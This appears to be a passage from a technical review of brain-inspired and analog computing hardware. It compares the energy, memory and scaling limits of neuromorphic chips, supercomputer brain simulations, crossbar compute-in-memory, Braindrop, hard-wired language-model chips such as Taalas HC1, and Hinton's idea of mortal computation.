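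Oh and Lee surveyed 17 recent papers on large spiking networks and found that none reported a measurement on neuromorphic hardware. Thirteen estimated energy by counting additions and allowing 0.9 picojoules for each, a figure for a 45-nanometre process. This method leaves out the energy used to fetch weights and send spikes, as well as the chip's idle power. In published measurements of Loihi 2, idle power was 58% to 88% of the total.

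Oh and Lee built a simulator that includes these costs. They used it to estimate that three published networks would use 30 to 78 times as much energy on chips like Loihi 2 as originally estimated, and 10 to 26 times as much even under the most favourable assumptions. The estimates were higher mainly because reading a weight from memory takes about 26 times as much energy as the addition. The simulator agreed closely with a more detailed one for the original Loihi, but it is less reliable for Loihi 2. After Oh and Lee calibrated it on one task, its prediction for another was too low by a factor of at least 11.

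Comparisons also differ in which parts of the system they include. Oh and Lee mention two reports of the same Loihi measurement that differ sevenfold because only one counted the ordinary processors on the chip. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), SpiNNaker2 ran each simulation step 100 to 1,000 times faster than a consumer processor or GPU and used far less energy. But exchanging data with the host computer took 10 to 100 times as much energy as it did with the processor or GPU, which could cancel the saving on a short job.

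Comparisons with GPUs also depend on the GPU's age. On the cortical model, the energy per event fell sixfold from the V100 to the RTX 4090. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, reports a comparison with the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020. The 478-fold figure is also for the most favourable case, as "up to" indicates.

### Brain simulations on supercomputers

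Ordinary supercomputers have run much larger brain models than neuromorphic machines have. In 2013 a Japanese and German team simulated 1.73 billion simple neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer. The machine drew about 12 megawatts and took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity, which is 2,400 times slower than real time.

Some researchers have since made the simulated neurons more detailed. A 2025 simulation on Fugaku, K's successor, covered the whole cortex of a mouse, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It calculated the currents along each neuron's branches, which takes so much arithmetic that each of the 145,728 computers handled only about 62 neurons. The simulation reportedly ran about 32 times slower than real time. Fugaku draws about 30 megawatts on a standard test, so the simulation probably used somewhat less. Simulating 86 billion such neurons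 at the same speed would take over 9,000 times as many computers and roughly 260 gigawatts.

Others have kept the neurons simple and increased their number. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which ran on 14,012 GPUs. Their own simulation, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, ran on 18,432 computers of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used brain scans to set the number of neurons in each small region and the strength of the connections between regions, and the program drew the individual connections at random.

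The run shows that memory limits a simulation of this size. The model needed at least 4,608 of LineShine's computers to fit in memory. Together they have about 2.7 petabytes, or 27 bytes per synapse, whereas estimates of the brain's storage often allow one byte per synapse. The simulation sustained 24 × 10^15 operations a second, about 1% of the 18,432 computers' peak rate, because updating a synapse takes little arithmetic and the processors mostly wait for data from memory.

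Communication was difficult because spikes make very small messages. On average, each process sent messages of 357 bytes to about 19,000 others, but the network is efficient only for messages of several thousand bytes. The group combined messages that were going the same way. Because spikes in a brain take time to travel, they also let spikes that were not due until many steps later cross the network while the processors did other work. These changes made the program up to 3.6 times as fast.

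To save memory, CerebroSim can regenerate a neuron's synapses from a random-number formula each time the neuron fires, as Izhikevich also did. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22%. Regenerating synapses works only if they never change, because the program would have to store any changes from learning.

The computation took about 49 minutes, but Feng and colleagues do not report how much brain activity it covered or how much power it used, so nobody can calculate the slowdown or the energy per synaptic event.

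No comparable simulation on JUPITER, Europe's largest supercomputer, appears to have been published, though Senk and colleagues named the machine as a target. JUPITER has 23,536 processors with 216 gigabytes of memory each, according to *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026). The total, 5.1 petabytes, would be enough for 10^14 synapses at 27 bytes each. Fugaku has about the same amount. *The First Star-by-star N-body/Hydrodynamics Simulation of Our Galaxy* (2025) lists it as having 158,976 computers with 32 gigabytes each. Even the whole of LineShine would have only half the memory required for 10^15 synapses.

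Large digital machines use less power than researchers once expected. *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* (Thakur, Molin and colleagues, 2018) repeated a projection that simulating a human-scale cortex would take a computer capable of 10^18 operations a second and 500 megawatts of power. The supercomputer JUPITER reaches that speed on about 16 megawatts.

### Scaling a wafer to the size of a brain

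DarwinWafer is a good machine to extrapolate from, because its builders measured its power use and its energy per synaptic operation. The table assumes that every wafer is full and uses 100 watts.

| | Wafers | Power |
|---|---|---|
| To hold 86 billion neurons | 570 | 57 kW |
| To hold 10^14 synapses | 15,600 | 1.6 MW |
| To hold 10^15 synapses | 156,000 | 16 MW |

Memory is the first limit, since even with the lower estimate, storing the synapses takes 27 times as many wafers as holding the neurons. The real number would probably be higher, because the rated capacity relies on compressing regular patterns of connections. At the density of the mouse simulation, 10^14 synapses would need about 100,000 wafers and 10 megawatts. If a human brain mapped onto Loihi 2 as inefficiently as the fruit fly's did, it would need 24 million chips, which would draw 54 megawatts at Hala Point's maximum power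 per chip.

The machine would need this much power mostly because it needs so much memory. Zhu and colleagues give a figure of 4.9 picojoules per event, which comes to about 340 watts for 10^14 synapses at 0.7 spikes per second. (Dividing the wafer's power by its peak speed gives only 1.6 picojoules, so the higher figure presumably applies to a more typical load.) The rest of the 1.6 megawatts would go to nearly idle chips, since the network would use less than a ten-thousandth of their peak speed. Turning off idle circuits could therefore save far more power than reducing the energy per event.

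Communication would be manageable in real time. If every spike travelled separately to each of its synapses as a five-byte address, and all those synapses were on other wafers, each wafer would receive about 180 gigabits a second. If four-fifths of the connections stayed on the same wafer, this would fall to 36 gigabits, which one of the 100-gigabit links that DarwinWafer supports could carry, ignoring the overhead of small packets. But the links would soon fill up if the machine ran faster than biology. At 20 times real time, the 36 gigabits would grow to more than 700, although the wafer's processors would still be almost idle.

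### What neuron counts leave out

As early as 2005, Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons, more than a human brain has, and almost 10^15 synapses on a cluster of 27 processors. One second of activity took 50 days to simulate, and the simulation had no abilities. Elephants also have more neurons than humans, about 257 billion, or three times as many, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum.

A network's abilities depend on its connections and the learned strengths of its synapses, but the usual tests of these simulations barely examine either. Researchers judge a run of the cortical model by whether its neurons fire at the right rates and with the right correlations. Senk and colleagues discuss a case in which a group replaced the model's individual synaptic weights with averages and the correlations did not change. A simulation can therefore pass the test without storing any information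 in the differences between its synapses. CerebroSim's results also concern firing patterns. Neurons fire less regularly in its model of epilepsy than in its healthy model, which may be useful for medicine, but the simulated brain receives no images or words and performs no task.

The gesture network on SpiNNaker2 has fewer than 8,000 neurons, and training lets it identify 92% of the gestures correctly. Its designers trained it on ordinary hardware and then copied the weights to the chip. Feng and colleagues left learning out of their model because biologists do not know enough about how synapses change across the whole brain. Even with that knowledge, the team would need a much faster machine to simulate learning, which takes from minutes to years. At the Fugaku simulation's reported speed, simulating one year of experience would take 32 years.

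## Measurements of analog chips and chips with a circuit for each connection

Large digital machines use a lot of power to store and move data. Several groups have instead built and measured chips with a separate analog circuit for each neuron, as Mead and Boahen proposed. Others have built digital chips with a separate circuit for each weight of an artificial neural network.

### Multiplying with a crossbar

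The basic circuit of analog compute-in-memory is a crossbar, a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at each crossing. Each row wire carries one input as a voltage, V. Each resistor's conductance, G (the inverse of its resistance), represents a weight. By Ohm's law, the current through the resistor is GV. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that flow into the same wire add up, so the current at the end of a column is

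I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ.

For example, inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts and conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens give currents of 2 and 3 microamperes, which add up to 5 microamperes in the column. Conductance cannot be negative, so designers often use two resistors per weight and subtract one current from the other.

A crossbar with 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiplications and additions at once without moving the weights. Each resistor uses energy equal to its conductance times the square of the voltage times the duration. At 10 microsiemens, 0.2 volts and 10 nanoseconds, this is 4 femtojoules, about a seventieth of what Nvidia's Rubin uses for one multiplication and one addition.

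Resistance in the wires limits the size of a crossbar. If each of the 256 resistors in a column passes 2 microamperes, the end of the column carries 512 microamperes. With 1 ohm of wire between neighbouring crossings, the column loses up to 66 millivolts, a third of the input voltage. Doubling the column's length quadruples the loss, so a large network needs many small crossbars with links between them.

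The adjustable resistor is usually a memristor or a phase-change cell, both of which keep their state without power. In a common type of memristor, a voltage pulse builds up or thins out a conducting filament in a film of metal oxide. A phase-change cell contains a material that conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass, and pulses of heat change the proportions of the two.

### A transistor as part of a neuron

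Analog chips can also imitate the neuron itself. A cell membrane stores charge like a capacitor. More of its ion channels open as the membrane voltage rises, much as a subthreshold transistor's current increases with its gate voltage, because in both cases heat has to carry charges over an energy barrier.

In a simple silicon neuron, input currents charge a capacitor while a transistor slowly drains it. When the capacitor's voltage gets high enough, a feedback circuit pushes it up sharply, sends a digital pulse and resets the capacitor.

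The charging time is CV/I, where C is the capacitance, V the change in voltage and I the current. With 1 picofarad, 0.1 volts and 10 picoamperes, the circuit takes 10 milliseconds to charge, which makes it about as slow as a real neuron. A thousand times more current makes the circuit a thousand times faster.

Very small currents save a great deal of power. In *Braindrop*, slides for a talk, Boahen (2019) wrote that a 10.35 watt-hour phone battery could power 4.3 billion transistors for about a day in digital operation and 1,000 years in analog. The analog figure implies a total power of about 1.2 microwatts. At 1 volt, each transistor would pass about 1,700 electrons a second, or 17 in 10 milliseconds. If electrons arrive at random, the count in 10 milliseconds typically varies by about 4, so a circuit running on such small currents is also imprecise.

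### The cost of precision

Rahul Sarpeshkar, who trained under Mead, analysed the trade-off between analog and digital circuits in the 1990s. Analog circuits need few parts, but the power and chip area they require rise more steeply with precision than those of digital circuits.

Thermal noise explains much of the difference. A circuit with a precision of b bits has to distinguish 2^b levels within its voltage range V, so the noise on its capacitor, √(kT/C), should be no larger than about V/2^b. This requires

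CV² ≥ kT × 4^b.

Each extra bit therefore quadruples the energy an analog circuit needs. In a digital circuit, an extra bit adds one stage to an adder, and multiplying two b-bit numbers takes roughly b² one-bit additions. *Recent Development in Analog Computation* (2015) describes the growth in energy as exponential for analog and polynomial for digital.

To find where analog and digital multipliers use equal energy, suppose that a practical analog multiplier uses 100 times the thermal minimum and a digital one uses Dally's figure of 1 femtojoule for each one-bit addition.

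| Precision | Analog multiplication | Digital multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.1 fJ | 16 fJ |
| 6 bits | 1.7 fJ | 36 fJ |
| 8 bits | 27 fJ | 64 fJ |
| 9 bits | 107 fJ | 81 fJ |
| 12 bits | 6,900 fJ | 144 fJ |

Analog circuits use less energy than digital ones up to 8 bits of precision, and more from 9 bits on. If the analog circuit used 1,000 times the thermal minimum energy, the crossover would fall to between 6 and 7 bits. A tenfold improvement in digital circuits would have the same effect. Analog circuits may also take up more space, because they usually avoid the smallest transistors, according to *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018).

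Averaging the outputs of many imprecise circuits does not avoid the high energy use, since halving the error takes four times as many circuits. Dividing the number among circuits uses much less energy. Three 4-bit circuits, each handling a third of a 12-bit number, would use 0.3 femtojoules in total instead of 6,900, though they would also need extra circuits to round each part and carry between parts, as digital arithmetic does.

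Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, therefore concluded that the most efficient computer mixes analog and digital computation. It spreads information over many wires, each with moderate precision. He thought the brain probably works this way.

According to *Recent Development in Analog Computation*, the brain's signals are typically only 1 to 10 times as large as their noise. This gives them about 3 bits of precision at most. AI developers have also moved to 4-bit numbers, and at that precision analog has a large advantage in the example. But lower precision makes digital arithmetic more efficient too, and the table leaves out several overheads of real analog chips.

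### Mismatch, drift and conversion

Small differences between transistors have a large effect below the threshold voltage. A 10-millivolt difference in threshold voltage changes the current by up to 47%. In simulations of 5,000 transistors in Boahen's slides, the logarithm of the current followed a bell curve. Shortening the transistors from 450 to 150 nanometres made the variation about 1.7 times larger, which is the square root of 3, as expected if random defects average out over a transistor's area. Halving the mismatch therefore takes four times the area, so analog designers gain much less than digital designers from smaller transistors.

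Stored weights can also change with time. The glassy part of a phase-change cell slowly settles into a more resistive state, and its conductance falls roughly as

G(t) = G₀ × (t/t₀)^(−ν),

where G₀ is the conductance at time t₀ and ν is often about 0.05. Between one minute and one year after programming, such a cell loses nearly half its conductance. If all cells drifted equally, the chip could correct for this by scaling up its outputs. But a cell with ν = 0.04 loses 41% and one with ν = 0.06 loses 55%, so some error remains.

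Finally, most chips have to convert a crossbar's output to digital form before sending it elsewhere. A converter's energy grows with the number of levels it distinguishes. At 10 femtojoules per level, an 8-bit conversion takes 2,560 femtojoules. That is 10 femtojoules for each of the 256 multiplications in a column, more than twice what the resistor uses. A 12-bit conversion would take 160 femtojoules per multiplication. Longer columns would spread the energy over more multiplications, but they lose more voltage in the wires and produce sums that need more levels. In some designs, conversion takes about half of all the energy.

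### Neurogrid and BrainScaleS

Neurogrid, completed at Stanford around 2009, has 16 chips with 65,536 analog neurons each. It gets its billions of connections from a mesh of transistors that spreads each incoming signal over a patch of neighbouring neurons.

BrainScaleS also gives each synapse its own circuit. The Heidelberg group left the chips on the wafer and added wiring between them. Larger currents make the circuits fast enough to simulate a year in 53 minutes. One 20-centimetre wafer holds up to 197,000 neurons and 44 million synapses, so storing 10^14 synapses would take 2.3 million wafers.

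| | Manufacturing process | Neurons | Speed compared with biology | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurogrid | 180 nm | 1 million | 1 times | about 100 pJ |
| BrainScaleS, one wafer | 180 nm | 197,000 | 10,000 times | about 100 pJ |
| Braindrop | 28 nm | 4,096 | 1 times | 0.38 pJ |

The 100-picojoule figures come from a comparison that Furber published in 2016. He listed IBM's TrueNorth, a digital chip with newer transistors, at 25 picojoules per event, so it used less energy per event than either analog machine.

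A newer chip, BrainScaleS-2, has 512 neurons and about 131,000 synapses and runs 1,000 times faster than biology. In 2022 Benjamin Cramer, Sebastian Billaudelle and colleagues showed that training can compensate for its mismatched circuits. They ran each training example on the chip, recorded what its neurons did, and used an ordinary computer to calculate how to change the weights, so the resulting weights suited that chip's flaws. The trained chip could classify up to 85,000 small images a second on less than 200 milliwatts, or about 2.4 microjoules per image.

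### Braindrop

Boahen's group and colleagues at Waterloo and Yale designed Braindrop so that people could program an analog chip without understanding its circuits (Neckar, Fok and colleagues, 2018, *Braindrop*). On earlier analog systems, users had to set the weights and currents separately for every chip, because no two chips behaved alike. A Braindrop user writes a set of equations, and software works out how to run them on a particular chip.

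The software uses the mismatch. As an input rises, each neuron starts firing at a different level and speeds up at a different rate. The software records these response curves and finds the weighted sum that best matches the function the user wants. In one example, the group fitted a smooth curve with 3, 8 and 30 neurons chosen from 1,024 on the chip. If all the neurons were identical, adding more of them would not help.

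Temperature changes the curves. In Boahen's slides, weights calculated at one temperature gave large errors at others, but fitting the weights to measurements at several temperatures kept the error about the same across the range.

Neckar and colleagues' chip, Braindrop, saves energy mainly by sending fewer digital pulses. In an ordinary design, every spike produces a weighted pulse for every output. Braindrop adds the weights to a running total and sends a pulse only when the total reaches 1, so ten spikes with a weight of 0.1 produce one pulse. A transistor mesh like Neurogrid's then spreads each pulse, so only one in several dozen neurons needs a direct input. In a small example, these two methods reduced 36 pulses to 4.

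Braindrop used 381 femtojoules per "equivalent synaptic operation" in typical networks, about 260 times less than Neurogrid. Going from a 180-nanometre process at 1.8 volts to a 28-nanometre process at about 1 volt would account for a factor of roughly 20, and the rest comes from the design and the way operations are counted. A group of 1,000 neurons that represents 10 quantities needs about 10,000 weights to read them out, but it counts as a network with a million connections. The 381 femtojoules is therefore the energy used divided by the number of operations that separate synapses would perform to do the same job, although the chip does not have those synapses.

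The chip fits 4,096 neurons into 0.65 square millimetres, or 6,300 per square millimetre. At this density, 86 billion neurons would cover about 14 square metres, the area of roughly 190 wafers. At 381 femtojoules per event, 10^14 synapses each receiving 0.7 spikes per second would use 27 watts, close to the brain's 20.

These figures leave out most of what would make such a machine hard to build. The 14 square metres include no memory for storing a separate weight for each synapse. In a 28-nanometre process, one bit of ordinary on-chip memory takes about 0.12 square micrometres, so one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would add nearly 100 square metres. The 27 watts exclude the power for sending messages between the 21 million copies of the chip's neuron array. Software would also have to measure and calibrate every copy. Mismatch would make the analog neurons harder to shrink with newer manufacturing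 than the memory.

### Phase-change and memristor chips

Crossbar chips store each weight separately. In 2023 Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM presented a 14-nanometre chip with 35 million phase-change cells. They ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on five of these chips, with accuracy close to the software version's. The network used more than 140 million cells, about three per weight, to reduce errors. At nine million weights per chip, 10^14 synapses would need about 11 million chips.

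The IBM chip did up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt, or 161 femtojoules for a multiplication and an addition. Rubin uses about 290 femtojoules, including the rest of the data centre, so the analog chip's advantage is less than twofold. The advantage is larger when a chip serves only one user, because a conventional processor then cannot reuse the weights it fetches. The IBM chip's figure also leaves out some digital processing that the group did elsewhere.

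USC Viterbi reports that Joshua Yang's team at the University of Southern California achieved high precision with imprecise analog devices by using several memristors for each number. The first stores an approximate value, the next stores the remaining error on a finer scale, and so on. As in the 12-bit example, this is much easier than making one device extremely precise.

In 2025 Zhong Sun's group at Peking University used a similar principle to solve systems of equations with memristors that stored only 3 bits each. One crossbar circuit quickly produced a rough solution, other crossbars calculated how far off it was, and the system repeated these steps to correct it. The group solved problems with 16 × 16 matrices to 24-bit precision. From these small experiments, the group projected that the approach could be 100 times more energy-efficient than digital processors. Repeated correction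 suits equations whose answers are easy to check, but a neural network's output usually has no such check.

The same year, Julian Büchel and colleagues at IBM retrained language models with up to 3.8 billion weights to tolerate the noise of analog hardware. In simulations, the models performed about as well as ordinary ones with 4-bit weights.

Chik describes a 2026 chip from Peking University that combines memory and a neural network in one array. It reconstructs the folded surface of a brain in less than half a second, at least 50 times faster than systems with Nvidia's A100, even though it is made with a much older, 40-nanometre process. Yang Yuchao, who led the work, hopes surgeons can use it to navigate during operations. The chip calculates the brain's shape, not the activity of its neurons, so the result does not show how well compute-in-memory would run a brain-like network.

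### One circuit each, or one circuit for many

Digital machines can use time-multiplexing because silicon is roughly a million times faster than neurons. At an average of 0.7 events per second at each synapse, one adder running at 1 GHz could serve 1.4 billion synapses, and about 70,000 adders could serve all 10^14 synapses. In a machine with an adder for every synapse, nearly all the adders would be idle at any moment.

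Time-multiplexing reduces the number of arithmetic circuits but not the amount of memory, and the machine has to move each weight to the shared circuit. Moving an 8-bit weight 1 millimetre takes about 100 times as much energy as adding it.

Physically mapped computing avoids this movement, but the extra circuits are practical only if they are small enough. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts a multiplier for two 4-bit numbers at roughly 250 transistors. Storing a 4-bit weight in ordinary on-chip memory takes only 24, so giving each weight its own multiplier makes a digital chip about ten times larger. In a crossbar, the device that stores the weight also does the multiplication, so a circuit for each connection needs almost no extra space.

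Analog neuron circuits are hard to share because their state is the charge on a capacitor. Swapping one neuron for another would mean converting that charge to a number, storing it and restoring it later. According to Neckar and colleagues, circuits that aren't shared have to be very small so that enough of them fit, which increases mismatch, and they draw current even when the neuron is silent.

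Braindrop compromises by having a physical circuit for each neuron but digital circuits for weights that serve many neurons in turn. Since real neurons have a thousand or more synapses each, sharing the circuits for synapses saves much more space than sharing those for neurons would.

A physically mapped machine is also less flexible. A network slightly too big for SpiNNaker2's processors to run in real time can run more slowly, as long as it fits in memory. If a network is too big for BrainScaleS, there are no circuits for the extra neurons, and the analog circuits cannot pause to wait for data.

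### Language models fixed in silicon

A digital chip can also have a place for every weight. The Toronto company Taalas has built one, HC1, that permanently contains Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) reports that the chip has an area of 815 square millimetres, has 53 billion transistors and comes on a card that uses about 200 watts.

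Taalas has not published exactly how the chip works. Its co-founder Ljubisa Bajic told The Next Platform that a single transistor stores a 4-bit weight and multiplies by it. This is compatible with the chip's total of 6.6 transistors per weight, which includes those for working memory and control.

Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that HC1 produces 17,000 tokens a second for one user. A language model uses all its weights for each token. Nvidia's B200 can read about 8 terabytes a second from memory, so if each weight takes one byte, it can read 8 billion weights at most 1,000 times a second. HC1 doesn't have this limit because it never fetches the weights.

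At 200 watts and 17,000 tokens a second, HC1 uses 12 millijoules per token, or 1.5 picojoules per weight. Fetching a one-byte weight from HBM takes about 28 picojoules, so HC1 uses far less energy than a conventional processor that serves one user at a time. The comparison changes when the conventional processor uses each fetched weight for many users. Rubin is rated at 0.29 picojoules per multiplication and addition, which is lower than HC1's figure, but Rubin has a newer manufacturing process, and HC1 might use less energy per token if it worked on several users' requests at once.

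HC1's weights are denser than Braindrop's neurons but still far from brain scale. Storing 10^14 connections would take 12,500 HC1 chips, compared with about 350 Rubin processors. The HC1 chips would cover 10 square metres and use 2.5 megawatts at full speed.

A drawback is that the model cannot change. Taalas can put a new one on the chip by redesigning two of its metal layers, and has working cards two months after receiving the weights. Users can also fine-tune the built-in model by adding small sets of adjustable weights. But Llama 3.1 was 19 months old when Taalas presented the chip, and Bajic acknowledged that it was not a leading model. Taalas also reduced the model's weights to 3 and 6 bits to fit it on the chip, which made the answers somewhat worse. The next generation uses a standard 4-bit format.

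Liu and colleagues designed a larger version on paper, for OpenAI's GPT-oss model with 120 billion weights. A separate multiplier for each weight would have needed 176,000 square millimetres of silicon and over 200 different sets of photomasks, the stencils for printing chips. They estimated that the masks would cost $6 billion.

Their solution puts the weights into the wiring. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, and each artificial neuron in this model has 2,880 inputs. The chip routes all inputs with the same weight to the same place, adds them up, and multiplies the sum once:

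ax₁ + ax₂ + ax₃ = a(x₁ + x₂ + x₃).

Each neuron then needs 16 multipliers instead of 2,880, and the path of each wire determines its input's weight. The chips differ only in their upper metal layers, so they can share 60 of the 70 masks. The design fits on 16 chips with a total area of 13,232 square millimetres and holds about as many weights per square millimetre as HC1.

Liu and colleagues estimate that the design would produce 249,960 tokens a second at 36 tokens per joule, which means it would draw about 6.9 kilowatts. They estimate that it would be 5,555 times as fast as an H100, but this implies that the H100 produces only 45 tokens a second. A GPU that serves many users at once produces far more in total. They estimate a much smaller cost advantage, 8.57-fold over three years with one update a year.

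The first set of chips would cost $184 million to develop, and each change of weights would cost another $44.3 million. At the same cost per weight, changing 10^14 connections would come to about $37 billion. A brain changes its synapses all the time, so hard-wired chips could at best copy a brain-like network that has finished learning.

Other designs suggest how much extra hardware changeable weights require. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) calculates that fixing the weights reduces the area of each multiply-and-add circuit by a factor of 4.85. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) estimates that changeable weights would require 6.8 to 11 times as much logic in its superconducting design, plus memory to hold the weights. *Ankhdjet* (2026) presents free software that turns a network's weights into a chip layout for a much older manufacturing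 process. Its results come from simulations, so HC1 remains the main evidence that the approach works in practice.

AMD, a large chipmaker, agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to use its technology alongside conventional AI processors (AMD, 2026). Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for iNews24 that the purchase closed in November at about $2.9 billion, up to $1.4 billion of which depends on later conditions.

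### Mortal computation

Hard-wired chips cannot learn, but anyone with the weights can make an identical copy. In a 2022 paper on learning methods, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed the reverse, hardware that can learn but cannot be copied exactly. Computer engineers normally ensure that a program runs identically on every machine. This allows the program to outlive any particular computer, but it requires precise digital circuits that use a lot of power. Hinton suggested giving up this guarantee and using cheap analog hardware whose parts all differ in unknown ways. Each machine would learn to use its own peculiarities.

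The learned weights would then be useless on any other machine, and the knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton called this "mortal computation" and thought it might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

Such a machine needs a way to learn other than backpropagation, which requires an accurate model of the calculation between each weight and the final error. Hinton's forward-forward algorithm works without such a model. The network receives real and false examples, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the false ones. In Hinton's tests on handwritten digits, the method had an error rate of about 1.4%, similar to backpropagation, but learned more slowly. These tests were simulations on ordinary computers, and the task is easy.

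A mortal machine could still teach another machine what it has learned. In distillation, a second network learns to give the same answers as the first. If the first network sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, its probabilities for all of them give the second network much more information than the correct label alone. But the second network needs a great many examples, and it becomes only an approximate copy of the first.

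By 2023 Hinton had come to think this was a serious disadvantage. Thousands of identical digital networks can each learn from different data and then average their weights, so every copy benefits from what the others learned. With a trillion weights, each exchange carries trillions of bits, whereas Hinton estimated that a spoken or written sentence carries about a hundred. He concluded that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence despite using far more energy.

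Working chips fall between the two extremes. The weights that Cramer and colleagues trained for BrainScaleS-2 depended on one chip's flaws, so they were mortal in Hinton's sense. A Braindrop program can move to another chip, but the software has to measure that chip's neurons and calculate new weights. IBM's phase-change chips can use weights from a network trained in software, with a small loss of accuracy. This required IBM to use several cells per weight and adjust them until they were close to the intended values, which takes some of the space and effort Hinton hoped to save.
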